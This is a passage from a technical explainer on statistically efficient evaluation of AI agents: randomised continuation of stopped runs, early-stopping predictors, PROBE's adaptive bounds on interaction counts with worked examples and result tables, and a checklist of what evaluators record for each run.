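Let m be a run's predicted chance of success and p the probability that it is allowed to continue. If all runs have the same remaining cost, the most efficient p is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), so a run with a 50% chance of success should be about 3.6 times as likely to continue as one with a 2% chance. If the predictions are poor, choosing p this way can give a less precise estimate than using the same p for every run. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes probabilities designed to do at least as well as both options.

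Those rules are for estimating an average, but a calibration curve also needs enough outcomes at each forecast. Suppose an evaluator has the budget for 100 full runs and has 300 tasks, of which 270 have a forecast of 0.9 and 30 have a forecast of 0.3. A random selection would include about 10 of the low forecasts, and their observed success rate would have a standard error of 0.14 if the forecasts are right. Running all 30 of them and 70 of the others would reduce this to 0.08, while the standard error at 0.9 would rise only from 0.032 to 0.036. The evaluator would then need to weight the results when calculating any average over all 300 tasks. Running new tasks is also usually a better use of the budget than repeating the same ones.

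Another way to save money is to stop a run once its outcome looks predictable. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to recognise runs that would succeed and another to recognise runs that would fail. For each agent tested, it used models trained only on other agents' runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs, saved 26% of steps, and changed the agents' estimated success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

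As in *Divergent Paths*, the recorded outcomes of the stopped runs are only predictions. About 6% of the predicted successes and 3% of the predicted failures were wrong. These errors partly cancel out in an overall success rate but may not among runs with similar forecasts. Shi and colleagues recommend using the method to compare versions of an agent during development and using full runs for final scores.

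Continuing a random quarter of the stopped runs would correct the bias while saving about 20% of steps. But for an agent that succeeds half the time, it would increase the variance by about a fifth, even if the predicted probabilities were exactly right. As in the example with stuck runs, the evaluator might do as well with fewer full runs.

Showing that a monitor is safe enough to use without random continuation can also take many full runs. Ruan and colleagues calculate how many successful runs an evaluator needs to show, with 95% confidence, that a monitor would let a given share of successful runs finish. Even if the monitor would have stopped none of n successful test runs, the highest share the evaluator can show is 0.05^(1/n). Showing 98% takes at least 149 successful runs, and showing 99% takes at least 299. An agent that succeeds half the time would need about 300 full runs to get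 149 successes.

### PROBE: predicting how long success will take

Lotan and colleagues combine random observation with a different kind of forecast, an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to complete a task. Their method, PROBE, is designed to make the bound hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. An interaction could be a model call, a tool call or a round of editing and testing.

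Their example is an organisation whose employees want to know how long an agent will take. If an employee stops a run early, the organisation can continue it in a sandbox, a separate environment where it cannot affect real work. Continuing every run would cost too much, so PROBE decides which ones to continue. In the simplest case, where no employee has started the task, it works as follows:

1. A model predicts the distribution of the number of interactions needed, and PROBE uses a high quantile of that distribution as the bound U.
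2. PROBE chooses a probability π. With probability π, the agent works until it succeeds or reaches U. Otherwise, the agent does not run at all.
3. If the agent reaches U without succeeding, PROBE records an error, e = 1. If it succeeds in time, e = 0.
4. PROBE combines this result with ρ, the model's estimate of the probability of an error. The error signal is ρ if the agent did not run, and ρ + (e − ρ)/π if it did.
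5. If the signal is above the target error rate α, the next bound uses a higher quantile. If the signal is below α, the next bound uses a lower one.

For example, let the true error probability be 0.10, the model's estimate 0.12 and π 0.25. The signal is 0.12 if the agent does not run, −0.36 if it succeeds within the bound and 3.64 if it does not. The average is

0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × (0.90 × −0.36 + 0.10 × 3.64) = 0.10

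which is the true probability, although the model's estimate was wrong. This is the doubly robust correction again, with probabilities that PROBE sets itself, so a better estimate only makes the signal less variable.

The update in step 5 uses a number a that cannot fall below zero:

new a = max(0, a + η × (signal − α))

The step size η controls how quickly the bounds change. The share of the predicted distribution above the bound is a fixed maximum times e^(−a), so increasing a lengthens the bound.

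### Choosing when to observe

The choice between running to the bound and not running at all comes from *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a method for predicting a lower bound on how many responses a language model can give to a prompt before producing an unsafe one. An evaluator who stops before the bound without seeing an unsafe response can't tell whether the bound holds. Any responses after the bound use up budget without helping to check it.

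Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities π to minimise the average weight, 1/π, within the budget. They show that the variance of the estimated error rate increases with this average if every prompt has the same chance of an error. When no probability reaches 1, the solution is π proportional to 1/√U.

Suppose half of an evaluator's tasks have a bound of 10 interactions and half have a bound of 90, and the budget is 10 interactions per task on average.

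| Rule | π for short tasks | π for long tasks | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every task | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Same expected cost for every task | 1.00 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Lowest average weight | 0.50 | 0.17 | 4 |

Davidov and colleagues tested this allocation on 99,442 prompts, using the small model Llama 3.2 1B and an automatic toxicity classifier. Their bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. When the limits were drawn independently of the prompts, the bounds were unreliable at small budgets.

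Their method collects all its data before setting the bounds and assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution. PROBE updates its bounds after each task and does not assume that tasks are independent or stay similar over time. It also chooses π differently, by estimating which value would bring the guaranteed coverage (the share of tasks for which the bound holds) closest to the target. PROBE can save unused budget for later tasks, but the expected total must stay within the allowance at every point.

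### What PROBE guarantees

Lotan and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, average coverage over a fixed number of tasks is at least the target minus a gap that PROBE can calculate from its records. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum π of 0.1 and 95% confidence, chance alone adds about 25 percentage points to this gap. They also prove that expected spending stays within the budget.

The coverage result requires independent censoring and positivity. PROBE's random draws guarantee independence, but positivity requires a budget large enough that every task has a minimum chance of being observed. The result also assumes that the limit does not change the agent's behaviour, and Lotan and colleagues note that the test for success must be reliable. Even when these conditions hold, the result applies only to average coverage over all tasks.

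The software engineering experiment used recorded agent runs and an average budget of 15 interactions per task. It compared PROBE with the original model's bounds and with a simpler method that updates the bounds using weighted errors. Each result is an average over ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks.

| Method | Coverage, target 90% | Average bound, target 90% | Coverage, target 80% | Average bound, target 80% |
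|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7% | 79.8 | 69.8% | 62.5 |
| Weighted errors | 97.4% | 258.2 | 91.3% | 191.6 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113.0 | 79.6% | 79.5 |

PROBE came closest to both targets, and its bounds were less than half as long as those of the weighted method. The weighted method's bounds were longer partly because Lotan and colleagues added a penalty that counts each task that did not run as an extra error. Without the penalty, the weighted method's coverage at the 90% target was only 84.2%. The experiment did not test how much of PROBE's advantage came from its choice of π.

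Lotan and colleagues measured the length of each run by the number of entries in its log, whether or not the agent had solved the task, and excluded runs with more than 300 entries. The results therefore show that PROBE can predict the length of a run, but not whether it can predict when an agent will produce a correct result.

The retrieval experiment had a similar limitation. The task was to predict how many relevant documents each medical search query had. With a 90% target and an average budget of 25, PROBE's coverage was again close to the target. The original model's bounds were too short, while the weighted method's were longer than necessary.

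The instruction-following experiment came closer to measuring time to success. One language model helped another satisfy a set of instructions over up to 200 turns, and Python scripts checked the responses. Lotan and colleagues' main reported result is that PROBE used close to the allowed 25 turns per task.

### A 90% bound is not a completion probability

A bound of 30 hours can hold for 90% of tasks without each task having a 0.9 probability of success within 30 hours. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, the bound could hold for all the easy ones and only 80% of the hard ones. An evaluator could even reach 90% coverage by giving 90% of tasks an enormous bound and the rest a bound of zero.

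The bound also leaves out most of the information in a completion probability. Two agents with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.30 of succeeding within 24 hours would both need a 90% bound longer than 24 hours. If an agent would fail more than 10% of tasks no matter how long it ran, no finite bound can hold for 90% of tasks. Failure rates on many current agent benchmarks are much higher than 10%.

Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, distinguish two kinds of calibration for predictions of when an event will happen. A calibration curve checks single-time calibration. Distribution calibration requires every quantile to be correct, so that 10% of events happen before the predicted 10% point, 50% before the predicted median, and so on. Checking a 90% bound tests only one quantile.

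Bounds are useful for setting limits and reserving computing time. If the bounds hold for 90% of tasks, an organisation that uses them as limits will cut off about 10% of runs before they succeed, a figure that includes runs that would never have succeeded. Completion probabilities are more useful for deciding whether a run is worth its cost, or which agent should attempt it. To check these probabilities with data from PROBE, the evaluator would have to let the selected runs continue to the forecast's horizon whenever the bound is shorter.

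### What to record

Many evaluations do not publish enough information for other people to apply these methods. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published evaluation set-ups and found that 69% did not document a token limit, 77% did not document a time limit and 93% did not document a cost limit. Researchers cannot tell which outcomes are missing, or choose the right weights, without information of this kind. An evaluator should keep the following for every run:

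| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Limits in hours, steps, tokens and dollars, even if the run ended earlier | Finding runs that could have reached the horizon |
| Cause of stopping, such as a submission, a particular limit, a monitor, a person or a crash | Separating wrong endings from cut-offs |
| Probability of continuing at each decision, and the result of the random draw | Calculating exact weights |
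| Progress markers with times, such as tests passed, repeated errors and spending | Correcting for progress-dependent stopping |
| Each forecast, with its time and horizon | Comparing forecasts made at the same stage |
| What the agent knew about its limit | Separating runs in which the agent may have adapted |
| Saved states | Continuing cut-off runs later |

It is easy to record why a run stopped while it is happening, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards. The Kenyan programme's database did not record why outreach workers had not looked for a patient, and the programme later added that information.

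An agent's knowledge of its limit matters more as developers train agents to adapt to limits. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained to work within a stated number of tokens, tool calls or steps. On AppWorld, one of the test environments, the agents adjusted their resource use to the stated budget, including budgets they had not seen in training. An evaluator should therefore save the exact instructions about the limit and any warnings the agent received during the run.

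A saved state should include the agent's files, its conversation history, the state of its environment, and the versions of the model and harness. If a run depends on a live website or another outside service, continuing it later may not give the same result as letting it run without interruption. For other runs, if the evaluator finds after the evaluation that too many outcomes are missing, they can use the saved states to continue a random sample of the cut-off runs.
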